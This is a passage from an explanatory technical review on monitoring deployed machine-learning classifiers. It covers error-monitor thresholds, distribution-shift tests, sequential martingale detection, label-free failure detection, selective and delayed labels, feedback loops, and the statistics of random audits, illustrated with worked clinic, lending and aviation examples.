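They also had to decide what makes a threshold good. They began with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 runs, the best threshold by this measure rejected every image in the test. This happens easily when errors dominate the tuning set. If a share π of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything catches all the errors and is right on a share π of alarms, so

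$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \pi \times 1}{\pi + 1}$$

When 90% of the classifier's answers are wrong (π = 0.9), a monitor that rejects everything gets an F1 score of 0.95. The researchers therefore balanced the tuning sets before using F1. As an alternative, they used the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything gets a g-mean of zero because it accepts no correct answers. In the tests, balanced F1 led to more cautious monitors, while the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

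The best thresholds came from tuning sets that contained the threat used in the test. Operators are least likely to be in this situation, because developers who know about a threat can usually add examples of it to the training data. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments may have overstated how well monitors handle unforeseen problems. This criticism also applies to Guérin and colleagues' comparison of monitors, which used the threshold with the best F1 score for each score-based monitor.

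Tuning on a broad mixture of threats did not make up for not knowing which threat the classifier would face. Including that threat in the mixture made no significant difference, because its examples were diluted among the rest. Without knowledge of the threat, tuning on ordinary images with the g-mean was the best choice overall. The mixture probably failed because no single threshold suited all its threats. Some gave correct answers scores that were far from normal, while others caused errors with scores that looked normal.

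### Monitors trained on degraded images

If engineers can name the likely threats, they can teach a monitor to recognise how much damage the classifier tolerates. The method needs labelled images during development but no labels in operation. For a classifier of seven German speed-limit signs, which was right on 98% of clean test images, the steps were as follows:

1. Take 4,110 labelled images and add haze and blur, each at five strengths including zero. The 25 combinations give 102,750 images.
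2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination. It was at least 70% on 15 combinations, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three.
3. Assign a response to each level: normal driving, reduced speed, or a safe stop or handover to a person.
4. Train a second network to recognise the level from a single image.

This monitor recognised the right level for 92% of test images. Always answering "normal driving" would have been right for 60%, since 15 of the 25 combinations belong to that level. The test was also fairly easy because the engineers shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the same sign could appear in both with different amounts of haze.

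The labels describe the accuracy of a whole group of images. An image with slight haze is labeled "normal driving" even if the classifier misreads it, and up to 30% of the answers at that level may be wrong without an alarm. The monitor is therefore better suited to choosing a speed than to rejecting individual answers. Its advantage over the four-property monitor is that it tolerates damage that the classifier also tolerates. But it was trained only on haze and blur, and the test does not show how it would respond to snow on a sign.

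### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began developing guidance on machine learning before most of these experiments. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, lists the current documents. The agency published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them under human oversight.

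According to *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), the guidance requires applicants to define the ODD rigorously and verify it. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise the certification guidance as two checks during operation: mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions, and a comparison of those conditions with the training distribution. These checks correspond to the first two monitors in the runway experiment.

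Valentin and colleagues read Issue 02 as identifying three things to monitor: the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Dario and colleagues divide monitoring differently. Their operating-conditions and training-data monitors both mainly check the input, while their model-failure category includes checks on both the output and the internal values. An applicant could therefore install all three of their monitors without separately checking the input, the output, and the internal representation.

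Binding rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act by publishing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation as a proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026.

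EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended operational domain are, and how the operator will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. The required effort depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. EASA says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A system without such verification needs other evidence.

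The conference paper does not set a minimum share of errors that a monitor must catch or a maximum for false alarms. An applicant with the runway monitors would have to justify accepting 10.5% of pictures with undetected errors and losing 31.1% to unnecessary rejections. The applicant would also need labelled pictures from the intended operation to show that those figures still apply.

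## Changes in the stream of inputs

The runway monitors examined one picture at a time, but a change in how often each kind of input appears can be detected only in a group of inputs. Suppose 20% of the screening classifier's test patients were over 70, and this month 30% of the clinic's patients are. One 75-year-old's record is no reason for an alarm, because the test data contained many similar records.

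*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, reports that operators use changes in the inputs as a proxy for performance because correct labels are often unavailable. But the proportions of different kinds of input can change without affecting accuracy, so a detected change does not necessarily mean that the classifier is performing worse.

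### Comparing two windows

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of inputs plausibly came from the same distribution. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, use a version that compares 200 cases with 200 others. With invented counts for the clinic, it works as follows:

1. **Reference window.** Take 200 patients from the test data. Of these, 40 (20%) are over 70.
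2. **Current window.** Take the 200 most recent patients. Of these, 60 (30%) are over 70.
3. **Statistic.** Calculate the difference between the two shares, which is 10 percentage points.
4. **Threshold.** Pool all 400 patients, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and calculate the difference again. Do this 999 times. If the distribution has not changed, the real division is just one more random division, so its difference should not stand out.

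Suppose 28 of the 999 random divisions give a difference of at least 10 points. Counting the real division as well, the result is

$$p = \frac{1 + 28}{1 + 999} = 0.029$$

This *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. A clinic that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.05 or less, so it would raise one here.

A test detects only changes that affect its statistic. For example, comparing patients' ages cannot reveal that a clinic now sees more women. For images, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy, which converts each image into many numerical features and compares the two groups' averages. Researchers can also compare the classifier's outputs, which is simpler but misses any change that does not affect the outputs.

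### Testing every day

A 5% risk is acceptable for one test, but a monitor runs many. If the clinic runs an independent test on each of 100 days and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$$

or 99.4%, and the clinic should expect about five false alarms. Real daily tests are not quite independent if they share a reference window. An unusual reference window can then cause false alarms day after day.

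The clinic could divide the 5% among the 100 tests and require *p* ≤ 0.0005 each day. However, 999 random divisions cannot give a *p*-value below 0.001, so the clinic would need more divisions. The test would also become less sensitive. With 200 patients in each window, the share of older patients would have to change by about 15 percentage points to cause an alarm, up from about 9. And the 5% would be used up after 100 days, although the classifier may stay in use for years.

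### Large windows

Collecting more patients makes the test more sensitive, but it then also detects changes too small to matter. Suppose the screening classifier flagged 45% of patients in the reference window and flags 46% in the current one:

| Patients in each window | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.000007 |

The change is the same in every row, and it hardly affects accuracy. By the earlier calculations, accuracy rises by 0.07 points under covariate shift and falls by 0.14 points under label shift. A very small *p*-value is strong evidence that something changed, but it does not measure the size of the change or its effect on the classifier.

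### Betting against an unchanged distribution

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated testing. One kind, the test martingale, measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, patient after patient, that the distribution has changed. Every bet is fair as long as the distribution stays the same, so the gambler can expect to become rich only if it has changed.

The bets concern a different *p*-value, calculated for each new patient. The monitor gives each record a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar earlier record. The new patient's *p*-value is the share of all patients so far, including the new one, whose score is at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the distribution is unchanged, the newest patient is equally likely to have any rank, so all *p*-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Many small *p*-values in a row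 suggest that recent patients are more unusual than earlier ones.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth by

$$h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on small *p*-values, and the multiplier is 1.5 − *p*. It averages 1 if nothing has changed, which is what makes the bet fair. An invented run shows how the evidence accumulates:

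| Patient | *p*-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 3.94 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 5.83 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 8.22 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 11.91 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 17.04 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 25.04 |

If the clinic sets its alarm to go off when wealth reaches 20, it goes off after patient 11. If nothing has changed, the probability that wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c* (Ville's inequality). With *c* = 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often and however long the clinic checks.

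To see why, imagine 100 clinics where nothing has changed. Each starts with 1 unit and stops betting if it reaches 20. Because the bets are fair, the clinics' expected total wealth stays at 100 units. On average, at most five can reach 20, because six would hold at least 120 units.

The drawback of this protection is that if the gambler always bets on small *p*-values while nothing changes, wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per patient and is near 0.01 after 100 patients. It would then have to grow almost 2,000-fold to cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore split the wealth among betting on small *p*-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and keep moving some of it between the three.

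The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a less strict alternative that allows false alarms but keeps the average time before one above a chosen minimum. It detects real changes sooner, so it may suit a clinic that can tolerate an occasional unnecessary check.

A test martingale can still raise an alarm over a harmless change, because it tests only whether the distribution is the same.

### When a shift is harmful

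A shift is harmful if it raises the classifier's error by more than the operator is willing to tolerate. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adopt a definition from Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, who track the average error since the start of operation. If err₀ is the error rate before deployment, errₖ the error rate at time *k*, and ε_tol the tolerance, a harmful shift has occurred once

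$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\text{err}_k \;>\; \text{err}_0 + \varepsilon_{tol}$$

The screening classifier has an error rate of 15%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the clinic wants an alarm when the average error rate over all patients so far exceeds 18%. Suppose the error rate stays at 15% for 900 patients and then jumps to 25%. The average exceeds 18% only after another 386 patients, even if the clinic knows every correct label. The definition therefore suits lasting deterioration better than a sudden failure that needs a same-day response.

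Whether a shift is harmful can depend on its cause, as with the streaming service's listening data. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a website whose logs suddenly show fewer page visits from younger users. The cause could be a real change in behaviour, faulty data, or a harmless marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers. A two-sample test on page visits gives the same alarm in all three cases.

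WATCH tries to adapt to harmless changes in the inputs instead of raising an alarm. It runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system reweights old cases to resemble the new ones. The other checks whether the model's predictions are still as close to the correct values as expected from the reweighted cases. An alarm from the second martingale alone points to concept shift. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work.

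In one test, a model predicted medical expenses with intervals meant to contain the true amount 90% of the time. The researchers changed the mix of people after 500 cases. After this change, the unadapted intervals contained the true amount more often than before. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not.

For concept shifts in three datasets, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while a method that tracks how often the intervals miss the true value needed 537 to 803. However, the two methods have different targets, since WATCH can respond to any departure from the expected pattern, while the slower method raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the intervals miss more often.

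The fifth version of the paper also corrects a theorem about independent *p*-values that had omitted a necessary condition. Prinster and colleagues state that the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experiments are unaffected. For the clinic, it matters more that the second martingale needs the correct value for every case. Without those values, only the input martingale can run, and it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

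### Predicting the classifier's errors

Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts, from the input alone, how large the classifier's error will be. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task if most errors occur in a recognisable group, such as patients with incomplete records.

The error predictor does not have to be accurate. The method uses labelled data to set a cut-off above which the predictor marks a case as a likely error, allowing at most 20% of the marks to be wrong. In operation, a sequential test raises an alarm if the share of marked cases rises too much.

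Suppose the predictor marks 10% of the screening classifier's test patients. The classifier is wrong about 8% of all test patients and right about 2% in this marked group. It is also wrong about another 7% of all test patients, whom the predictor leaves unmarked. In operation, the predictor marks 16% of patients.

To interpret this increase, the method assumes that mistaken marks never become more common than they were in testing. At most 2% of current patients are then marked by mistake, so the classifier must be wrong about at least 14%. Amoukou and colleagues offer two ways to use this number, which lead to different decisions here if sampling error is ignored:

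- Compare it with the classifier's whole error rate in testing, 15%. There is no alarm.
- Compare it with the share of marked errors in testing, 8%. There is an alarm.

The comparison with 8% detects more shifts, and the main experiments use it. But it does not prove that the total error has risen. If the unmarked errors have disappeared, the classifier is now wrong about 14% of patients, slightly fewer than before.

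The assumption can also fail when the predictor is exactly as reliable as before. If one mark in five is still mistaken, the 16% includes 3.2% mistaken marks, which exceeds the limit of 2%. The method would then estimate the marked errors at 14% or more, when they are really 12.8%. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

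Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. For example, if a new diagnostic guideline changes which patients should be diagnosed, the predictor still marks the same patients as before, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The largest test on natural shifts used US census data. The researchers trained a separate income classifier for each state and Puerto Rico on data from 2014, then applied each to the other regions and to data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors without the cut-off detected only 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were false. In this test, an alarm from the full method was therefore good evidence of harm, but the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of safety.

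### Classifiers built to disagree

Another method, Detectron, trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on new inputs. If the training data largely determine the answers for the new inputs, the extra classifiers cannot disagree much without also failing on the training data. Widespread disagreement therefore shows that the training data do not determine many of the new answers.

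Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a version called D3M that needs no training data once the classifier is in use, an advantage for a clinic that may not keep other patients' records. It has three steps:

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of one fixed score.
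2. Take a sample of ordinary inputs and draw many alternative sets of answers from these ranges. Record the largest share of inputs on which any alternative disagrees with the classifier. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
3. In operation, calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

D3M relies on disagreement rising when the classifier gets worse and staying low otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it works under certain conditions on the shift and the correct labels, but a clinic cannot check those conditions without labels. An answer may still be right when the alternatives disagree on it, and all the alternatives can share the classifier's mistake.

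The table shows how often three methods detected a known deterioration from 50 unlabelled inputs, with the permitted false-alarm rate set at 10%:

| Data | Two-sample test on outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| New photographs of familiar classes | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 87% | 96% | 99% |

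On the new photographs, the two-sample test's detection rate was barely above its permitted false-alarm rate. The disagreement methods did much better, but D3M's detection rate on the heart disease records varied between runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later half-years, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods tested. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and every method detected the shift, so D3M's advantage was in avoiding unnecessary alarms.

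### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier was used to detect 14 findings in each image. A two-sample test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, later, the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's ranking score, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same throughout.

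The inputs had changed without a visible loss of performance. But accuracy may have changed even though the ranking score was stable, because that score does not depend on how common a disease is. In the screening example, label shift raised accuracy from 85% to 89% without changing how well the classifier separates ill patients from healthy ones. Averaging can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues simulated a different mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more likely to change. The researchers also did not correct the *p*-values for repeated testing.

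In the simulations, whether a two-sample test detected a change depended on which group grew and on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each window, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test detected an increase in the share of men only when it reached 40% with 4,000 images, and never detected it with 500. A small provider might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so an alarm could come too late to help.

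Changes in inputs and performance can also occur together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a classifier for feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The classifier's ranking score fell on every test set from outside the original data, and a two-sample test detected sudden changes in the X-ray equipment and patients' ages. Kore and colleagues recommend obtaining labels and measuring performance again after a drift alarm, which makes sense whether or not the change is harmful.

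### Changes that the classifier ignores

Badea and colleagues shifted the internal values of X-ray classifiers in ways that could not affect the classifiers' answers. These networks compute 1,024 internal values for each image, and the last layer combines them into a small number of outputs, so many different sets of internal values give exactly the same outputs. No output changed by more than a rounding error, and a test on the outputs raised no alarms, but a two-sample test on the internal values raised an alarm in all six trials.

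They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. The test on internal values raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. Changes in the average output best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while the signals from internal values predicted it no better than a constant guess. However, one of those signals best predicted losses in the ranking score, so the best monitor depends on which kind of harm the operator wants to detect.

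Both classifiers had failed the study's minimum standard before the experiment began, so the results are better evidence about how to evaluate monitors than about how these monitors would perform in a hospital.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework that includes monitors of this kind. Developers list the system's requirements, such as correctness, fairness and privacy, and find the points in the system where each could fail. Because they cannot check most of these requirements directly, they choose a measurable surrogate for each. For correctness, the surrogate may be a test for distribution shift. The monitor then checks the surrogate, and the system can respond to the result with a warning or a fallback.

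Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a design for a heart disease system that combines heart recordings, ultrasound images and patient records. They relied on earlier tests of the individual methods and ran no experiments, so the paper does not show how many errors such a system would catch.

They suggest that testing whether a correctness monitor detects artificially altered data may be enough to check it. The test on internal values would have passed easily by that standard, since it raised alarms in 97% of cases. But it also raised alarms over changes that could not affect any answer, so Guérin and colleagues' advice to judge a monitor by the errors it finds applies here too.

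### Adding a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about the type of shift by collecting a few correct labels during operation. A second model supplies substitute labels for the rest, and the correct labels show how inaccurate the substitutes are.

Suppose the screening classifier appears to be wrong on 12% of unlabelled patients when the clinic compares it with the substitute labels. Among patients with correct labels, it appears to be wrong on 11% by the same comparison but is actually wrong on 16%. The clinic adds the 5-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error of 17%. Poor substitute labels make this estimate less precise but do not bias it.

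In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error exceeded the tolerance at step 600:

| Monitor | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | Around step 800 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | Around step 760 |
| Unlabelled images only | None during the experiment |

Adding the unlabelled images triggered the alarm about 40 steps earlier, which saved about 40 labels. The gain was similar in a test on a question-answering language model, where the error exceeded the tolerance at step 280 and the alarms came around step 500 instead of 530. The researchers allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, which is high for a clinic. A stricter limit would delay the alarms.

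The guarantee covers any kind of shift, including one caused by a new diagnostic guideline, but only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. If the clinic learns the diagnosis only of patients who return with symptoms, the classifier's error rate on those patients may differ greatly from its error rate on the rest, which would make the correction wrong.

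## Labels obtained in operation

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, performance monitoring mostly meant comparing predictions with ground truth. A clinic that wants a random sample of correct diagnoses usually has to pay for one. Many operators instead rely on the labels they get from ordinary work. These labels may arrive late, cover only some decisions, change because of the decision, or be wrong.

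### Late labels

A hypothetical lender uses a classifier to predict whether applicants will repay a one-year loan. On 1 January it approves 1,000 loans, and 60 of the borrowers default during the year, five each month. At the end of March the lender knows of 15 defaults but cannot yet count any loan as repaid. The classifier was wrong about every loan with a known outcome, so its measured accuracy is 0%. If the lender counts open loans as repaid, the figure is 98.5%. The true accuracy is 94%, but the lender can calculate it only a year after making the decisions.

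*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how such delays affect an alarm. In the simulation, a classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When labels arrived immediately, a detector that reacts to a drop of more than 5% raised an alarm soon after the decline began. A one-week wait for labels delayed the alarm by several time steps of 1.7 days each. With waits of months or years, which the paper describes as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The monitors that used no labels gave no reliable signal either.

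### Labels for only some decisions

A lender that uses a classifier to approve loans never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, however long it waits. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and later sees 35 defaults. The classifier was right about 95% of the approved applicants. Its accuracy over all applicants could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 96.5%, if all of them would have defaulted.

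The literature calls these selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the average loss over all applicants cannot be determined from them without further assumptions. Lenders often use "reject inference", in which a model trained on approved applicants predicts what the rejected ones would have done. This assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same record behave alike, which is doubtful if a loan officer turned someone down because of something said in the interview.

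Reweighting the approved applicants requires the same assumption, and it also fails for any kind of applicant the lender never approves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing labels.

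Retraining on the approved cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which, after deployment, every case with a known outcome has the same input and the same label. A model trained on such data can end up arbitrarily far from one trained with full information.

A comparison of two ways of making decisions can be easier than measuring either one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses a result for randomised trials in which one group of loan officers has help from an AI system and the other does not. Suppose each group decides on 1,000 invented applications:

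| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| With AI | 800 | 752 | 48 |

Let *G* be the unknown number of applicants per 1,000 who would repay. The officers without AI wrongly approve 35 applicants and wrongly reject *G* − 665, a total of *G* − 630 errors. The officers with AI wrongly approve 48 and wrongly reject *G* − 752, a total of *G* − 704. Random assignment makes *G* the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The officers with AI therefore make 74 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants, although neither group's total is known.

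The cancellation does not work for an AI system that would decide alone but has never done so. Suppose 10% of all applicants were rejected by the officers but would be approved by the system. Those applicants could make the system's error rate anywhere from ten points lower to ten points higher than the officers'. The trial can narrow this 20-point range, because one group of officers may approve the kind of applicant that the other rejects.

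The lender could also obtain some of the missing labels by approving a few rejected applicants at random. If it approves 30 of the 300 and 12 default, it can estimate that 120 of the 300 would have defaulted. Its estimate of the classifier's accuracy is then (665 + 120) / 1,000 = 78.5%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The lender takes on 12 bad loans to get this estimate, and it still has to wait a year to see which loans default.

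### When testing depends on what the classifier cannot see

Selective labels can also reverse a classifier's ranking of patients. In a hypothetical emergency department, 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Forty of them have a heart disease that the ECG does not show. Doctors order a definitive test for 36 of these 40 because of their symptoms, and for 48 of the other 960. The disease is present in 36 of the 84 tested patients (43%) and in 4 of the 916 untested patients (0.4%).

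Suppose 30% of patients with an abnormal ECG are ill, whether or not doctors test them. A model trained on the tested patients then learns that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk of illness than an abnormal one. This is correct for tested patients, but among untested patients an abnormal ECG indicates the higher risk.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a similar pattern in real emergency patients. They trained three ECG models on patients who had an invasive examination of the coronary arteries, to predict whether doctors would then reopen or bypass an artery. The ranking scores were 0.740 to 0.770 among examined patients. Among patients who had neither this examination nor a stress test, the models' scores for predicting a serious heart event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The good scores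 applied to a small minority, since only 2,437 visits included the invasive examination and 65,854 included neither test.

Nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries, so the two groups' scores use different outcomes, and part of the drop may come from that difference. A second experiment gives better evidence that the training label matters. Schubert and colleagues trained models on different heart conditions in a Chinese hospital and applied them all to the same untested American patients. The model for acute blockages, which often show on an ECG, scored 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk from the angina model, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

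In the simulation, weighting the tested patients by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weighting them by the true probability of testing did prevent it, but that probability depended on clinical signs that the model never received.

### Labels that the decision changes

A prediction of illness can lead to treatment that prevents the illness. An invented hospital classifier flags 200 of 1,000 departing patients as likely to return within a month. Without further care, 100 of these 200 would return, as would 40 of the 800 it clears. The hospital arranges a follow-up appointment for every flagged patient:

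| Effect of the follow-up | Flagged patients who return | Flags that appear right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 86% |
| Prevents 60% of returns | 40 | 20% | 80% |
| Prevents all returns | 0 | 0% | 76% |

The classifier gives the same answers in every row, but it appears worse the more it helps patients. A hospital that looked only at the last column might switch it off. Among cleared patients, the bias can instead make the classifier look better than it is. If doctors notice 20 of the 40 who are at risk and prevent their return, 97.5% of the cleared patients appear to have been cleared correctly, when the true figure is 95%. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes both biases.

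The obvious remedy is to measure only untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine when this works. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their average error rate says little about everyone else's. The hospital should instead compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether their actual rate of illness has changed. This is valid under either of two conditions:

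- Among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would fall ill.
- The decision is related to it, but the resulting bias stays constant. If untreated patients always fall ill five points less often than comparable patients overall, a rise from 25% to 35% among them still indicates a rise of ten points.

The second condition fails if doctors change their habits, for instance because they have begun to distrust the classifier. In one simulation, when doctors changed their habits just as the classifier deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. Too much trust can also delay detection. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remained untreated, so a change concentrated among high-risk patients took much longer to detect.

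A hospital can avoid relying on either condition by choosing at random which flagged patients receive the follow-up. If 160 of the 200 flagged patients get an appointment by lottery and 20 of the other 40 return, each of those 40 represents five flagged patients, so the hospital correctly estimates that 100 of the 200 would return without the follow-up. But if the follow-up prevents 60% of returns, about 12 of those 20 patients returned only because the hospital withheld it to obtain labels. This method is acceptable only where withholding the follow-up is ethical.

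The 2023 simulations compared monitors on randomised data and on ordinary records. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment detected changes fastest when they affected all patients, but was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomisation sped up detection of changes in treated patients but slowed it for changes in untreated patients, who were more numerous in the ordinary records.

### Labels that are another judgement

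A label that arrives on time may still be wrong. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists several sources of medical labels and warns that all of them can be biased. These sources include experts' readings, instrument measurements and proxies, such as using the cost of care to estimate the need for it.

Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 95% of cases, and the expert whose labels are used to check it is right on 96%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 91.4% of cases, so the classifier appears less accurate than it is. If the expert makes mistakes only where the classifier does, they agree on 99%, and the classifier appears more accurate than it is. A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer before giving a label may be swayed by it, which would also make the classifier appear more accurate.

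More labels from the same expert reduce sampling error but not this bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that ordinary records cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out may require a separate study, such as one using a more expensive test that is not prone to the expert's errors.

### The arithmetic of a random audit

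In a random audit, the operator draws cases by lot and pays for a reliable label on each one. This solves the problem of selection, provided that a label can be obtained for every case drawn. If the audit finds an error rate *p* among *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 labels and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many labels. The total number of cases hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 400 labels give almost the same margin for a million patients as for 20,000.

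If the audit finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A classifier with error rate *p* gets *n* random cases right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 400 labels reveal no classifier errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.75%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels with no errors. At five minutes per label, that is 2,500 hours of an expert's time. One error would raise the number of labels required to about 47,000.

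Audits estimate the error rate on a rare class much less precisely than the overall error rate. If 10% of the screening classifier's patients are ill, a random sample of 400 includes about 40 ill patients. The audit might find 36 false alarms and 8 missed patients, which gives an overall error rate of 11% with a margin of 3 points. But the estimated share of ill patients missed is 20% (8 of 40), with a margin of 12 points.

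*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) distinguishes two guarantees for a person detector. One limits missed people as a share of all images, and the other limits them as a share of the images that contain a person. If only 2% of images contain a person, a detector that never finds anyone satisfies the first guarantee with a 5% limit. That detector fails the second guarantee, but checking the second guarantee requires enough images that contain people.

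### How long an audit stays valid

An audit estimates accuracy for the cases from which the operator drew the sample. To apply the result to later cases, the operator must assume a limit on how fast accuracy can change, because they cannot establish one from unlabelled inputs. Suppose an audit finds an error rate of 5%, with a margin of error that extends up to 7.1%, and the operator assumes that the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. Thirty days later, the upper bound on the error rate is 10.1%.

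Strict limits on the error rate go out of date fastest. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 percentage points, and one day of the same drift could be ten times that. At 100 labels a day, the audit would also take 300 days, and the oldest labels would be out of date before it ended. Such a limit is therefore believable only for a task that barely changes.

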